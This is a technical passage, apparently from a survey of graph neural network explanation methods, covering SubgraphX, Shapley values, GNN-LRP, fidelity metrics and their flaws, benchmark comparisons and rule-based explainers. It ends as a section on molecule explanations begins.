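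The choice of the 12 nodes also affects the running time and the quality of the explanations. On 50 molecules, starting with the nodes that have the most edges took 21.5 seconds per molecule, and starting with those that have the fewest took 107.2 seconds. The slower order gave somewhat better explanations, scoring 0.66 rather than 0.61 on the fidelity test described below.

### The Shapley value of a subgraph

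The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. SubgraphX treats the candidate subgraph G as one player and every node outside it as another. If P is the set of all players and f(S) is the predicted probability when only the players in S are present, the value of G is

φ(G) = Σ |S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|! × [f(S ∪ {G}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of other players. The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in S come before G when all the players line up in random order. φ(G) is therefore the average change in the output when G joins, over all possible orders.

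In the two-neighbour example, with the edges to A and B as the players, there are only two orders.

| Order | Change when A joins | Change when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.9866 | 0.0067 |
| B, then A | 0.0067 | 0.9866 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4967 | 0.4967 |

Deleting A from the full graph lowers the output by less than 0.007, yet A has a Shapley value of about 0.497. The deletion effect is the change in output when this edge alone is removed, while the Shapley value is A's share of the difference in output between having no edges and having both, with neither edge given priority. The two Shapley values add up to that whole difference, 0.9933, but the two deletion effects add up to only 0.0134. The deletion effect is needed to check whether a prediction would survive the loss of one link, and the Shapley value is better for explaining where the prediction came from.

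An edge's Shapley value does not show whether it is redundant with another edge or complements it. If the constant in the network is changed from −5 to −15, the network outputs yes only when both edges are present, whereas before either was enough. Each edge's Shapley value is still 0.4967. An interaction index distinguishes the two cases. For two players, it is the effect of adding both together minus the effects of adding each alone, which is −0.98 for the original network and +0.98 for the changed one. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) explain in *TN-SHAP-G* that a negative index indicates redundancy and a positive one indicates that the players complement each other.

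SubgraphX assigns a value of 0.4967 to the subgraph containing v and A, and 0.9933 to the subgraph containing v, A and B. If the size limit is three nodes, both neighbours stay in the explanation, but if it is two, A and B tie, as they did under GNNExplainer's objective. Yuan and colleagues also considered feeding each subgraph to the network and using the output as its score. The scores would then be 0.9933 and 1.0000, so a subgraph with one neighbour would score almost as high as the one with both.

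The Shapley value's axioms only govern how credit is divided within one game, so Yuan and colleagues claim too much when they write that the axioms guarantee correct and fair explanations. Muschalik and colleagues list the axioms: the values add up to the total, a player who never changes the output gets zero, interchangeable players get equal values, and the values for a combination of models are the same combination of the models' separate values. But SubgraphX compares candidates from different games, since it treats each candidate as a single player in its own game. The axioms also don't establish whether f(S) is a sensible measure of what the network does without the other nodes.

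### Nearby nodes and sampling

For a five-node candidate in a 25-node graph, the formula sums over 2²⁰ sets, or about a million, and the search must score many candidates. SubgraphX therefore approximates the value in two ways.

First, for a network with L layers, SubgraphX counts only the nodes within L edges of the candidate as players and always treats the others as absent. Yuan and colleagues argue that a subgraph mostly interacts with these nodes, because messages travel no further. But two nodes can interact without exchanging messages. In the two-neighbour example, which has one layer, A and B are two edges apart, and v combines their messages. If the candidate is A alone, B is always absent, so A's score becomes 0.9866 instead of 0.4967.

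Muschalik and colleagues proved that if the pooling and the output layer are linear, such interactions occur only among nodes that all lie within L edges of some common node, so two interacting nodes can be up to 2L edges apart. When they used a small neural network as the output layer instead, interactions also appeared beyond this range, although the accuracy was comparable and the simpler explanations looked similar. They advise checking the assumption carefully for such networks. The same caution applies to SubgraphX's own tests, because most of the networks there used max pooling, which isn't linear, and SubgraphX scores probabilities, which aren't linear in the network's raw scores.

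Second, SubgraphX samples 100 sets of players S, computes f(S ∪ {G}) − f(S) for each and takes the unweighted average. This estimates the Shapley value if the sets are drawn according to the weights in the formula, for instance by shuffling the players and taking those ahead of G. Flipping a coin for each node would produce too many medium-sized sets, so the average would estimate a different quantity.

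More recent methods get accurate Shapley values for single nodes with far fewer runs of the network. Muschalik and colleagues used their theorem to build GraphSHAP-IQ, which computed exact values for a 30-atom molecule in 7,693 runs instead of about a billion. It only works on networks with linear pooling and a linear output layer. TN-SHAP-G, which doesn't have this restriction, fits a compact model, shaped like the input graph, to the network's outputs for a sample of node sets, then calculates the Shapley values from that model. Heidari and Rabusseau report that on molecules of up to 20 atoms, 50 runs gave a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the exact values, while ordinary sampling needed 500.

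### What replaces a removed node

To compute f(S), SubgraphX sets the features of the nodes outside S to zero. It leaves the nodes and edges in place because graphs are very sensitive to changes in structure. A zeroed node still counts towards its neighbours' degrees in a GCN and can still relay messages between them, so the score reflects the node's features more than its position.

Muschalik and colleagues, like Heidari and Rabusseau, instead fill in the average features of the graph's nodes. This can change the Shapley values even when the network and the graph stay the same. If v in the two-neighbour example also has the feature 1, the average is 1, so replacing A or B changes nothing and every Shapley value is zero. The same would happen on BA-2Motifs, where all nodes have identical features.

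Replacing node features with zeros avoids that problem, but in a molecule whose features record each atom's element, a row of zeros represents an atom of no element, which does not occur in the training data. Average features have much the same problem because they represent a blend of elements. Removing the nodes leaves fragments, and Muschalik and colleagues warn that GNNs trained on particular structures, such as molecules, perform poorly on isolated subgraphs.

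Heidari and Rabusseau call the replacement a modelling decision that defines the game, which seems right. No replacement is neutral, so a Shapley value means little to someone who doesn't know which one the researchers used. The choice of output also matters. If f is the score before the sigmoid, each edge in the example is worth exactly 10 and the interaction between them is zero, so these values no longer show the redundancy.

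### Experiments and running times

Yuan and colleagues tested SubgraphX on three-layer GCN, GAT and GIN networks. They used BA-Shapes, BA-2Motifs, two molecular datasets and Graph-SST2, which contains 70,042 sentences they had turned into graphs of linked words. The molecular datasets were MUTAG, with 188 compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations, and BBBP, with 2,039 compounds labelled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier.

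In the examples Yuan and colleagues show, SubgraphX picked out exactly the house motif in a BA-2Motifs graph. For a negative film review that the network had classed as positive, it highlighted the words "truly going to inspire", which plausibly explains the error. On MUTAG it highlighted the carbon rings. Yuan and colleagues counted this as a success, though Luo and colleagues had treated highlighting the rings as a mistake.

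The main measurement was fidelity, the drop in the predicted probability after setting the features of the explanation's nodes to zero. At similar explanation sizes, SubgraphX had the highest fidelity in five of six combinations of dataset and network, and came slightly behind PGExplainer on BA-Shapes. The test somewhat favours SubgraphX because its own scoring also sets node features to zero. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer choose edges, and they look for a subgraph that preserves the prediction rather than one whose removal changes it.

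The survey by Yuan and colleagues also includes the opposite test, which keeps the explanation and removes the rest of the graph. With explanations covering about 30% of the graph, SubgraphX again did best on five of six datasets. The exception was BA-2Motifs, where the probability fell by 0.07 with SubgraphX's explanations and by 0.02 with PGExplainer's. SubgraphX's lead therefore holds across both tests, though the same research group ran both comparisons.

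The running times below are averages per graph for 50 BBBP molecules with about 25 atoms each.

| Method | Time | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, every set of nearby nodes | over 10 hours | none reported |
| Tree search, sampling from all nodes | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

Yuan and colleagues credit their approximations with making SubgraphX 11 times faster than sampling from all nodes. But that version drew 1,000 samples per score and SubgraphX drew 100, so most of the gain probably comes from the smaller sample. Limiting the players may make 100 samples enough, but the comparison doesn't test this separately.

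SubgraphX takes much more computation than GNNExplainer, which needs a few hundred steps in total. A descent that removes 15 nodes one at a time scores up to 180 subgraphs. Each score takes 100 samples, and each sample takes two runs of the network, for a total of up to 36,000 runs. A minute or so per molecule is acceptable for a chemist with a few compounds to examine, but the search tree grows quickly with the graph. Li, Yang and colleagues left SubgraphX out of their tests on citation networks because it doesn't scale to graphs of that size.

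### Tracing a prediction back along walks

SubgraphX needs only a network's inputs and outputs, while GNN-LRP also uses its weights and internal values. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) developed GNN-LRP in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*. They based it on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score back layer by layer to the input.

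In a GCN, suppose channel k at node K has received some of the score. The share that goes back to channel j at a neighbouring node J is proportional to

λ_JK × h_j × w_jk

where λ_JK is the mixing coefficient between the two nodes, h_j is the value of channel j, and w_jk is the weight from j to k. GNN-LRP divides this product by the sum of all such products feeding into k, so the shares add up to what k received. To make the result less noisy, Schnake and colleagues also enlarge the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ, with γ chosen by the user.

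GNN-LRP gives a separate score to each walk, which is a sequence of nodes with one node per layer boundary. A walk can stay at the same node from one layer to the next because each layer includes the node's own features. Walk scores show whether a node matters by itself or through its connections, which scores for single nodes don't show. They also show whether a message crossed an edge in an early or late layer.

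The two-neighbour example has one layer and a score of 15 before the sigmoid. The walks from A and from B contribute equally, so each gets 7.5. These values come from the calculation with both edges present, so there is no need to decide what should replace a missing edge. But they depend on the rule for dividing the score. A simpler rule, which multiplies each input by its gradient, gives each walk 10 and leaves the constant −5 unassigned.

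Schnake and colleagues tested the scores by adding nodes to an empty graph in order of relevance, and by removing nodes from the full graph while trying to keep the output unchanged. GNN-LRP did best in most of these tests, often by a small margin, but GNNExplainer scored slightly higher on adding words in a sentiment task (20.23 against 20.05, where higher is better). Yuan and colleagues found less consistent results in their survey. On BA-Shapes, GNN-LRP's fidelity of 0.34 was the highest of any method, just above SubgraphX's 0.32. On BBBP it was 0.09, below the 0.12 for a random choice and far below SubgraphX's 0.45. They also point out that users need a separate propagation rule for each kind of GNN, which makes the method hard for non-experts to use.

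### Scoring subgraphs by message passing

GNN-LRP can score a subgraph by adding up the relevance of every walk that stays inside it, but the number of walks makes this difficult. In a network with seven layers, a walk visits eight nodes, so a subgraph of five nodes can contain up to 5⁸ = 390,625 walks. The original method needs a separate backward pass for each walk.

*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake et al., ICML 2022) shows how to compute the same total without listing the walks.

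The method works because a walk's relevance is a product with one factor per layer, and a sum of such products can be factored. For example, ac + ad + bc + bd equals (a + b)(c + d), which takes one multiplication instead of four. The algorithm starts at the last layer and stores a running total for each node in the subgraph. One layer further back, each node's total is the sum of the totals of the subgraph's nodes it feeds into, weighted by the sharing rule. This is the combined relevance of all the partial walks from that node to the output. At the input layer, the totals add up to the subgraph's score. For five nodes and seven layers, this takes at most 7 × 25 = 175 transfers between nodes, and the number of transfers grows in proportion to the number of layers.

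Xiong and colleagues timed how long both methods take to score a given five-node subgraph. On BA-2Motifs with a three-layer GIN, the time fell from 224 milliseconds to 4.2 milliseconds. With seven layers, it fell from 142 seconds to 9.8 milliseconds, a factor of more than 14,000. On Graph-SST2 with a three-layer GCN, it fell from 316 seconds to 30 milliseconds. Finding the best subgraph still requires a search, and Xiong and colleagues used a greedy one that adds or removes one node at a time.

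They also changed which walks the score counts. The original score ignores any walk that leaves the subgraph, so it measures how well the subgraph works alone but not how much the rest of the graph depends on it. The new version includes every walk that touches the subgraph, and multiplies the walk's relevance by a number α between 0 and 1 for each visit to a node outside the subgraph. With α = 0.5, a walk with two outside visits counts for a quarter of its relevance. On BA-2Motifs, values near 0 worked best, as expected when everything outside the motif is random. On MUTAG and Graph-SST2, a larger α often ranked the nodes better. With the best α for each method, GNN-LRP beat GNNExplainer, gradients and Grad-CAM (a relative of CAM) in six of eight comparisons, but a user who can't run such a test would have to guess α.

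*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related algorithm that finds individual walks. It replaces the sums in the backward pass with maxima, so each node stores its best partial walks instead of a total. The algorithm finds the most relevant walks exactly between single channels and approximately between nodes, in polynomial rather than exponential time.

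## Testing explanations by deleting parts of the graph

For most real graphs, nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers often test an explanation by deleting part of the graph and running the network again. Yuan and colleagues used this kind of test to compare SubgraphX with other explainers. Such tests need no planted motif, and they check explanations against the network's behavior rather than people's expectations. But the results depend heavily on exactly what researchers delete and on how the network behaves on graphs unlike its training data.

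### Fid+ and Fid−

Let f(G) be the probability that the network gives to its predicted class on the full graph G, and let S be the explanation subgraph. The two standard scores are

Fid+ = f(G) − f(G without S)

Fid− = f(G) − f(S alone)

averaged over many graphs. Fid+ should be high, because deleting a necessary explanation changes the prediction. Fid− should be low, because a sufficient explanation preserves the prediction on its own. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also gives a combined score, the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, which is low if either part is low.

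Names for these metrics vary, so it is safer to check the formula. For example, *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) gives "sufficiency" as another name for Fid+, which most researchers treat as a measure of necessity.

In the two-neighbour example with both edges present, the scores are as follows.

| Explanation | Output without it | Output with it alone | Fid+ | Fid− | Combined |
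|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9933 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.013 |
| A and B | 0.0067 | 1.0000 | 0.9933 | 0 | 0.997 |

As before, A alone is sufficient but not necessary, so the combined score strongly favours the explanation that contains the whole graph. This weakness is general because both scores ignore the size of the explanation, which makes the entire input trivially the best one, as *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) points out. Comparing two explainers by these scores only makes sense if their explanations are about the same size.

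### Graphs the network has never seen

A network learns to be accurate on graphs like those in its training data, so its output may be more or less arbitrary on the out-of-distribution graphs that deletion can produce. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an explanation in MUTAG consisting of the NO₂ group, which has only two edges. To compute Fid−, researchers feed these two edges to a network trained only on whole molecules. If the predicted probability falls, the reason may be that the explanation is wrong, or just that the input is unlike the training data.

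The two-neighbour example shows how this can happen. Suppose every node in the training data had either no neighbours or two. Networks with the constants −5 and −15 would both classify all of these nodes correctly, so the training data would not favour either constant. But the networks disagree about a node with one neighbour. Edge A looks sufficient in the network with −5, where its Fid− is 0.0067, and useless in the one with −15, where its Fid− is 0.9866.

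In such a case, the score still correctly describes what each network would do with a single edge. That is useful for finding out how the network's output would change if a link were missing. It is less useful for finding out how the network distinguishes toxic molecules from harmless ones, because no molecule looks like the graph left after the deletion.

Zheng and colleagues take the second view. They define a good explanation as one that is small and for which, among the graphs that occur in practice and contain it, the rest of the graph gives almost no further information about the prediction. This definition involves no deletion, but estimating how well an explanation meets it would take far too many graphs, so researchers need a score they can compute that ranks explanations in the same order. Zheng and colleagues proved that Fid+ minus Fid− does this in one idealised case, where a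 fixed motif determines the label, edges occur independently, and the network is right about every possible graph. They argue that the score often fails to give the same ranking when the network is reliable only on typical graphs.

### Robust fidelity

Their fix is to delete fewer edges. Robust Fid+ deletes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁ instead of deleting all of them. Robust Fid− keeps the whole explanation and also keeps each edge outside it with probability α₂. Both scores are averages over many random draws. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the original scores. If α₁ is 0 and α₂ is 1, nothing is deleted and both scores are always zero. Zheng and colleagues used 50 draws with α₁ at 0.1 and α₂ at 0.9, so each draw deletes about a tenth of the edges in the explanation for Fid+ and about a tenth of the edges outside it for Fid−.

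To test the scores, they damaged the planted motifs by removing some correct edges and adding some incorrect ones, then checked whether each score worsened as the explanation got further from the motif. A perfect Fid+ would have a rank correlation of −1 with this distance. For a GCN on MUTAG, the correlation was only −0.19 for the original Fid+ and −1.00 for the robust version. On Tree-Cycles, the original had the wrong sign, at 0.23, while the robust version had −0.99. The original Fid− had similar problems, and its robust version largely fixed them.

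These correlations measure agreement with the motif, which is evidence of faithfulness only if the network uses the motif. In one case, a GIN on Tree-Grid, every version failed. Both the original and the robust Fid+ had a correlation of +1.00, so they gave better scores to worse copies of the grid. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the network generalises poorly on this dataset. It may instead rely on something other than the grid, in which case the scores may have been right and the motif the wrong reference for judging them.

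The theory behind the repair also has strict assumptions. The main proof assumes that each class has its own motif and that the network becomes gradually less reliable as a graph differs from typical graphs by more edges. It also assumes that the explainer returns either the exact motif or nothing, so it doesn't cover partly correct explanations. Users also have to choose α₁ and α₂ without knowing how quickly their own network becomes unreliable.

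Deleting fewer edges works less well when the evidence is redundant. With α₁ = 0.1, both edges in the two-neighbour example disappear in only 1% of draws. The explanation containing both therefore has a robust Fid+ of only 0.011, even though the answer is no without them. This is still higher than the 0.0007 for edge A alone. With 50 draws, however, there is a 61% chance that the two edges never disappear together, in which case the estimate would be close to zero.

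Other researchers tried different ways to make the test fairer. OAR, which Zheng and colleagues list as concurrent work, judges an explanation by how well the prediction withstands adversarial changes to the graph. GInX-Eval, also concurrent, fine-tunes the network after removing edges. This adapts the network to the reduced graphs, but the score then describes a slightly different network from the one the user wanted to understand. *F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes a robust framework for explainable AI, not only for graphs.

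### A common template

Azzolin and colleagues showed that nearly all of the available scores follow one template. Researchers choose a set of allowed changes to the graph, a probability for each change and a way to measure the effect on the output, then average the effect. Changing only the complement, the part of the graph outside the explanation, measures sufficiency, and a small effect is good, whereas changing the explanation measures necessity, and a large effect is good.

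| Sufficiency score | Change to the complement | Measure of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | set its features to zero | KL divergence, a distance between the two sets of class probabilities |
| Fid− | delete all of its edges and features | change in the predicted class's probability |
| Robust Fid− | delete random edges | change in the predicted class's probability |
| Probability of sufficiency | multiply its features by the explainer's scores | whether the predicted class stays the same |

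The necessity scores Fid+, robust Fid+ and probability of necessity make the matching changes to the explanation itself.

Scores that share a template aren't interchangeable. Azzolin and colleagues proved that an explanation with a perfect score under one choice of changes can have the worst possible score under another. Suppose an explanation is perfectly sufficient when researchers only set features to zero, and consider a second set of changes that produces none of the same graphs. If one graph in the second set contains the explanation but changes the network's prediction, assigning all the probability to that graph makes sufficiency as bad as the measure allows. The proof requires only that the sets of changes are finite and that one such graph exists, and both conditions are common in practice.

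The proof uses the least favourable second set of changes, so it shows that scores can disagree but doesn't establish that they usually do. Azzolin and colleagues also measured the disagreement on Motif2, a dataset of artificial graphs in which a house, a ring or a crane-shaped motif determines the class. They scored LECI, GSAT and CIGA, three networks that select a subgraph and predict from it. One version of the test allowed replacing the complement with that of another graph or removing edges from it, and the other allowed only removing edges. They ran both versions on graphs like the training data and on graphs where the motifs are attached to an unfamiliar base. The table shows sufficiency, rescaled so that higher is better.

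| Network | Familiar, replace or remove | Familiar, remove only | Unfamiliar, replace or remove | Unfamiliar, remove only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 | 83 ± 6 | 88 ± 6 |
| GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 | 76 ± 2 | 79 ± 3 |
| CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 | 85 ± 9 | 86 ± 3 |

The top rank changes from LECI to GSAT on familiar graphs and from CIGA to LECI on unfamiliar ones. These swaps are weak evidence by themselves, because the differences are no larger than the variation across the five training runs. CIGA's position changes much more, from clearly last on familiar graphs to level with LECI on unfamiliar ones. By contrast, the ranking was the same in all four tests on a dataset of handwritten digits turned into graphs.

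Azzolin and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score means little unless its settings are known, and that a bank, for example, shouldn't be able to certify its explanations while keeping the settings secret. They recommend allowing more kinds of change when the stakes are high or someone might tamper with the input, and fewer when only small disturbances are likely.

### Explanations padded with irrelevant edges

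Fid+ also has a flaw that doesn't involve unfamiliar graphs. Azzolin and colleagues illustrate it with nodes in a line, u₁ ← u₂ ← … ← uₙ, and a one-layer network that makes a prediction about u₁. The single layer passes messages to u₁ only from u₂, so a perfect explanation contains just the edge between them. A padded explanation contains every edge in the line.

To compute Fid+, researchers delete the whole explanation. This leaves u₁ with no neighbours in both cases, so the score is the same. Fid− is also the same for both, because both explanations preserve the prediction exactly. Robust Fid+ has the same problem. It deletes each edge independently, so the chance of deleting the one edge that matters is α₁, however many useless edges the explanation contains.

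The solution is to delete a fixed number of edges, b, chosen at random from the explanation. Suppose only one edge is relevant and b is 1. The deletion always removes that edge if the explanation contains nothing else, but only one time in ten if the explanation also contains nine useless edges, so padding lowers the score.

If b, the number of edges deleted, grows in proportion to the explanation, the chance of deleting the relevant edge stays about the same, so padding the explanation with irrelevant edges no longer lowers its score. If b grows with the input graph, the score depends on parts of the graph outside the explanation. Suppose an explanation has two edges, one of them relevant, and b is 10% of the graph's edges. The relevant edge is deleted half of the time in a graph with 10 edges, but always in a graph with 20. Azzolin and colleagues set b to a share of the average graph size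 in the dataset, so that it is the same for every graph.

They compared this repaired score with robust Fid+ on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, keeping either the 30% or the 90% of edges that GSAT ranks as most relevant.

| Necessity score | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Fid+ | 18 ± 2 | 21 ± 2 |
| Repaired score | 54 ± 4 | 34 ± 2 |

An explanation that contains nine tenths of the graph explains little, yet its robust Fid+ score is slightly higher. The repaired score falls by more than a third.

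The repair doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, because a test that deletes too few edges can easily miss evidence that appears in two places. In the two-neighbour example with b = 1, the test deletes either A or B but never both, so the explanation containing both edges scores 0.0067, the same as edge A alone. With b = 2, it scores 0.9933. In their main experiments, Azzolin and colleagues set b to 5% of the average number of edges, which is a single edge if the graphs average 20.

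### Why a perfect score would be uninformative

Finding better scores and explainers that maximise them isn't a useful goal for the networks in Azzolin and colleagues' proof, because their only strictly faithful explanation is everything that can reach the output.

These networks are injective, meaning that different inputs always give different internal vectors. Researchers value injectivity because a network needs it to match the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart. GIN is designed to match this test.

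To prove this, suppose an explanation leaves out an edge or feature that message passing can carry to the output. Because the network is injective, changing that element changes the internal vector, and so changes the output at least slightly. The explanation is therefore not strictly sufficient, and a strictly sufficient one must contain everything that can reach the output. Conversely, an explanation that contains all of this is strictly faithful, because nothing outside it can affect the output and any change inside it changes the output.

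The proof covers tasks with two classes and allows only changes that remove or alter elements. If researchers could also add nodes and edges, there might be no strictly faithful explanation, since they could always attach a pattern that belongs to the other class. For node predictions, the proof requires that messages travel only between neighbours, which rules out networks with an extra node connected to all others. The score must also change whenever the probabilities do, so the result doesn't hold for scores that count only changes in the predicted class.

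The two-neighbour network satisfies this because its outputs for zero, one and two edges all differ. Its only strictly faithful explanation contains both edges. That would still be true if the weight were 3 or −0.2 instead of 10, so the explanation gives no information about what the network has learned.

Giving up injectivity doesn't guarantee that a strictly faithful explanation exists. Suppose the network averaged each node's neighbours' features instead of adding them. Deleting B would then leave the output unchanged, so A would be strictly sufficient if deletion is the only change allowed. But deleting A would also leave the output unchanged, so A isn't necessary. The pair isn't a strictly faithful explanation either, because deleting one of its edges has no effect.

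The result depends on allowing no tolerance, so a change of 0.0067 in the output counts the same as a change of 0.99. With a tolerance of 0.01, edge A is sufficient in the original network and B is redundant, which is useful to know. Faithfulness is therefore still a reasonable goal if the size of the explanation is traded off against the error it allows. Azzolin and colleagues similarly suggest aiming for explanations that are faithful enough and smaller than the full computation graph. They also cite work questioning whether training can produce truly injective networks, so it is uncertain how often the theorem applies exactly. Self-explaining networks can avoid the result in principle, because their final classifier receives only the selected subgraph.

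### Benchmarks that disagree

Researchers had tried to establish the reliability of explainers mathematically some years earlier. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, measured the unfaithfulness of an explanation for a node as the average distance between the network's outputs with and without the unimportant parts, over a set K containing the node and slightly altered copies of it. They proved that this is at most

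γ × (1 + |K|) / |K| × ‖Δ‖

Here ‖Δ‖ is how far removing the unimportant parts moves the node's vector, and γ is the most the network's weights can magnify that movement. They also proved limits on how much an explanation can change when the input changes a little.

These bounds are of limited practical use. They imply roughly that an explanation cannot be very unfaithful if the parts it leaves out hardly affect the node's vector, which isn't surprising. And since they are only upper limits, a smaller bound for one explainer doesn't prove that it is more faithful than another. The paper's experiments on nine real datasets were more informative. Randomly chosen edges were about as faithful as the explainers' choices, and sometimes more so. Gradient methods did poorly on both faithfulness and stability.

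In the benchmark study *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about gradients. They generated about two million explanations with eight explainers, using two-layer GCN and GAT networks on ten node and edge tasks. Their main measure of faithfulness is pertinence. They delete edges in the explainer's order of importance until the prediction changes, and compare this with deleting edges in random order. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output further than the random order, so an uninformative ranking should score about 0.5. They also count the deletions needed to change the prediction.

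The table gives pertinence for edges. Input×Gradient multiplies each input by its gradient, and Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Explainer | Node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
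| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

GNNExplainer ranks edges barely better than chance, but it ranks features much better (0.90 for node classification, against 0.94 for the best methods). Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient as the default because it takes less than 0.03 seconds per explanation, while GNNExplainer takes about one to three seconds.

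They attribute GNNExplainer's poor result to its lack of access to the inside of the model, which is doubtful because GNNExplainer computes gradients through the network at every step. A more likely reason is that it is optimized to find edges that preserve the prediction, while pertinence rewards edges whose deletion damages it. He and colleagues' finding that the mask mostly discards the size of the gradients also supports this view, since a mask with many nearly equal values ranks edges almost arbitrarily.

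Pertinence also has a weakness, because it counts ties as failures. In the two-neighbour example, deleting A first and deleting B first have the same effect at every step. Every possible ranking therefore has a pertinence of 0, and the benchmark's own guidelines, which reject anything below 0.5, would reject every explanation of this network. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge that ties push some scores below 0.5. Deleting parts of the graph also produces unfamiliar graphs, but the comparison with random deletions probably cancels part of that effect.

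The disagreement with Agarwal and colleagues comes at least partly from different definitions. Their faithfulness score keeps the explanation and removes the rest, whereas pertinence removes the explanation first. They call an explainer stable if its explanation changes little when the input changes a little, while Nerini and colleagues call it stable if two runs on the same input give the same explanation. A gradient method passes the second test automatically because it involves no randomness.

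This second kind of stability helps with the question that Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov left open, whether GNNExplainer's results vary because of the explainer or because the network was retrained. With the trained network fixed, GNNExplainer's stability was between 0.96 and 0.99, where 1 means identical masks. That suggests much of the variation came from retraining the network. But two masks whose values are all close together would also score close to 1, even if they ranked the edges differently.

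The benchmark leaves out PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP because they didn't meet its requirements for software licences and for producing both edge and feature scores on every task. It also has no whole-graph tasks, and its code is proprietary, so others can't easily repeat it.

### Comparing different networks

Nerini and colleagues compared explainers on the same networks. Proszewska and Siddharth developed a framework, AIM, to compare the explanations of different networks, including ones designed to be readable. AIM has ten scores. Two compare explanations with known answers, five concern explanations of single predictions, and three concern the patterns a network has learned overall. For sufficiency and necessity, AIM records only whether the predicted class changes, because probabilities from different networks aren't on a common scale.

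Proszewska and Siddharth reviewed 19 earlier papers and found that 16 had tested sufficiency, but only two of these had taken out-of-distribution graphs into account. They count AIM as a third. Its sufficiency test keeps the explanation and a random half of the other nodes, so it removes less of the graph than Fid− does. Its necessity test, however, removes the explanation and about half of everything else, so the remaining graph is usually further from the training distribution than the one Fid+ would leave. The necessity test can also attribute the effect of other deletions to the explanation. In the two-neighbour example, if v always stays, edge A gets a necessity of 0.5 because half of the draws also delete B.

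AIM gave mixed results for readable networks. Some were graph kernel networks, which compare each node's surroundings with small learned graphs and predict from the similarities. Others compared parts of the input with learned prototypes. The table shows how much the explanations overlapped with the known answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Network | BA-2motifs | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|
| GIN with Integrated Gradients | 0.51 | 0.78 |
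| GKNN (graph kernels) | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| KerGNN (graph kernels) | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| ProtGNN (prototypes) | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| GAT with Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Only one of the readable designs scored about as well as an ordinary GIN with a post-hoc explainer. The scores are somewhat inflated for every network, because Proszewska and Siddharth chose the cut-off between relevant and irrelevant nodes that gave the best match.

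More seriously, when Proszewska and Siddharth randomly altered the learned graphs and prototypes that are supposed to make these networks readable, the explanations of individual predictions often changed little. The networks may therefore depend on these patterns less than their design suggests. Many patterns were also redundant, responding to the same inputs. A revised kernel network, XGKN, did better on several scores and reached overlaps of 0.50 and 0.80, but its designers had used AIM to decide what to improve, so AIM isn't an independent test of it.

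### Rules that score well before anyone sees them

Some explainers describe a whole model with logical rules, such as "if the graph contains pattern 1 but not pattern 2, the network predicts toxic". They usually turn parts of graphs into abstract concepts, learn a rule over those concepts, and then pick a subgraph to represent each concept to the user. Fidelity here means the share of graphs on which the rule and the network give the same answer. Researchers have usually computed it from the concepts rather than the subgraphs.

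*LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed how misleading this can be. GraphTrail, a leading method of this kind, has a fidelity of 66% on a dataset of mutagenic molecules when scored on its concepts. But none of the subgraphs it displays is chemically valid or occurs in the dataset, so a chemist who applied the rule as displayed would never find a matching molecule.

Geng and colleagues therefore propose data-grounded fidelity, which applies the rule using the subgraphs that users see. A graph counts as correct only if exactly one class's rule fits it and the network predicts that class.

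Their own method, LogicXGNN, ties each concept to actual examples in the data from the start. For every node, it computes a code for the shape of the neighbourhood that message passing can reach. A decision tree finds the few channels of the pooled vector that best separate the classes and sets a threshold for each. LogicXGNN then records which of these thresholds each node's own vector exceeds. The code and these on-or-off values together define a concept. A second decision tree learns which combinations of concepts go with each class, and further trees translate the concepts into conditions on the input features. In a small worked example, the resulting rule is that the network predicts class 1 if some node has exactly two edges, and class 0 otherwise.

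Geng and colleagues report that LogicXGNN improves data-grounded fidelity by more than 20% on average and runs 10 to 100 times faster than earlier methods. The score favours their method in one respect, because rules from a single decision tree can never fit two classes at once, while other methods lose points whenever their rules do. A rule can also match the network's answers on all the data and still be wrong about what the network requires. In the two-neighbour example, if every node in the data had either no neighbours or two, the rule "yes if both edges are present" would match the network's answer for every node, although a single edge is enough for a yes.

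## Explanations of molecules checked against chemistry

With molecules, researchers can sometimes check an explanation against something other than the network's own output. They can run laboratory tests on compounds that contain the highlighted substructure, as in a search for new antibiotics. They can also label molecules by a known chemical rule, as in the B-XAIC benchmark, so that they know in advance which atoms matter.

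### The antibiotic search

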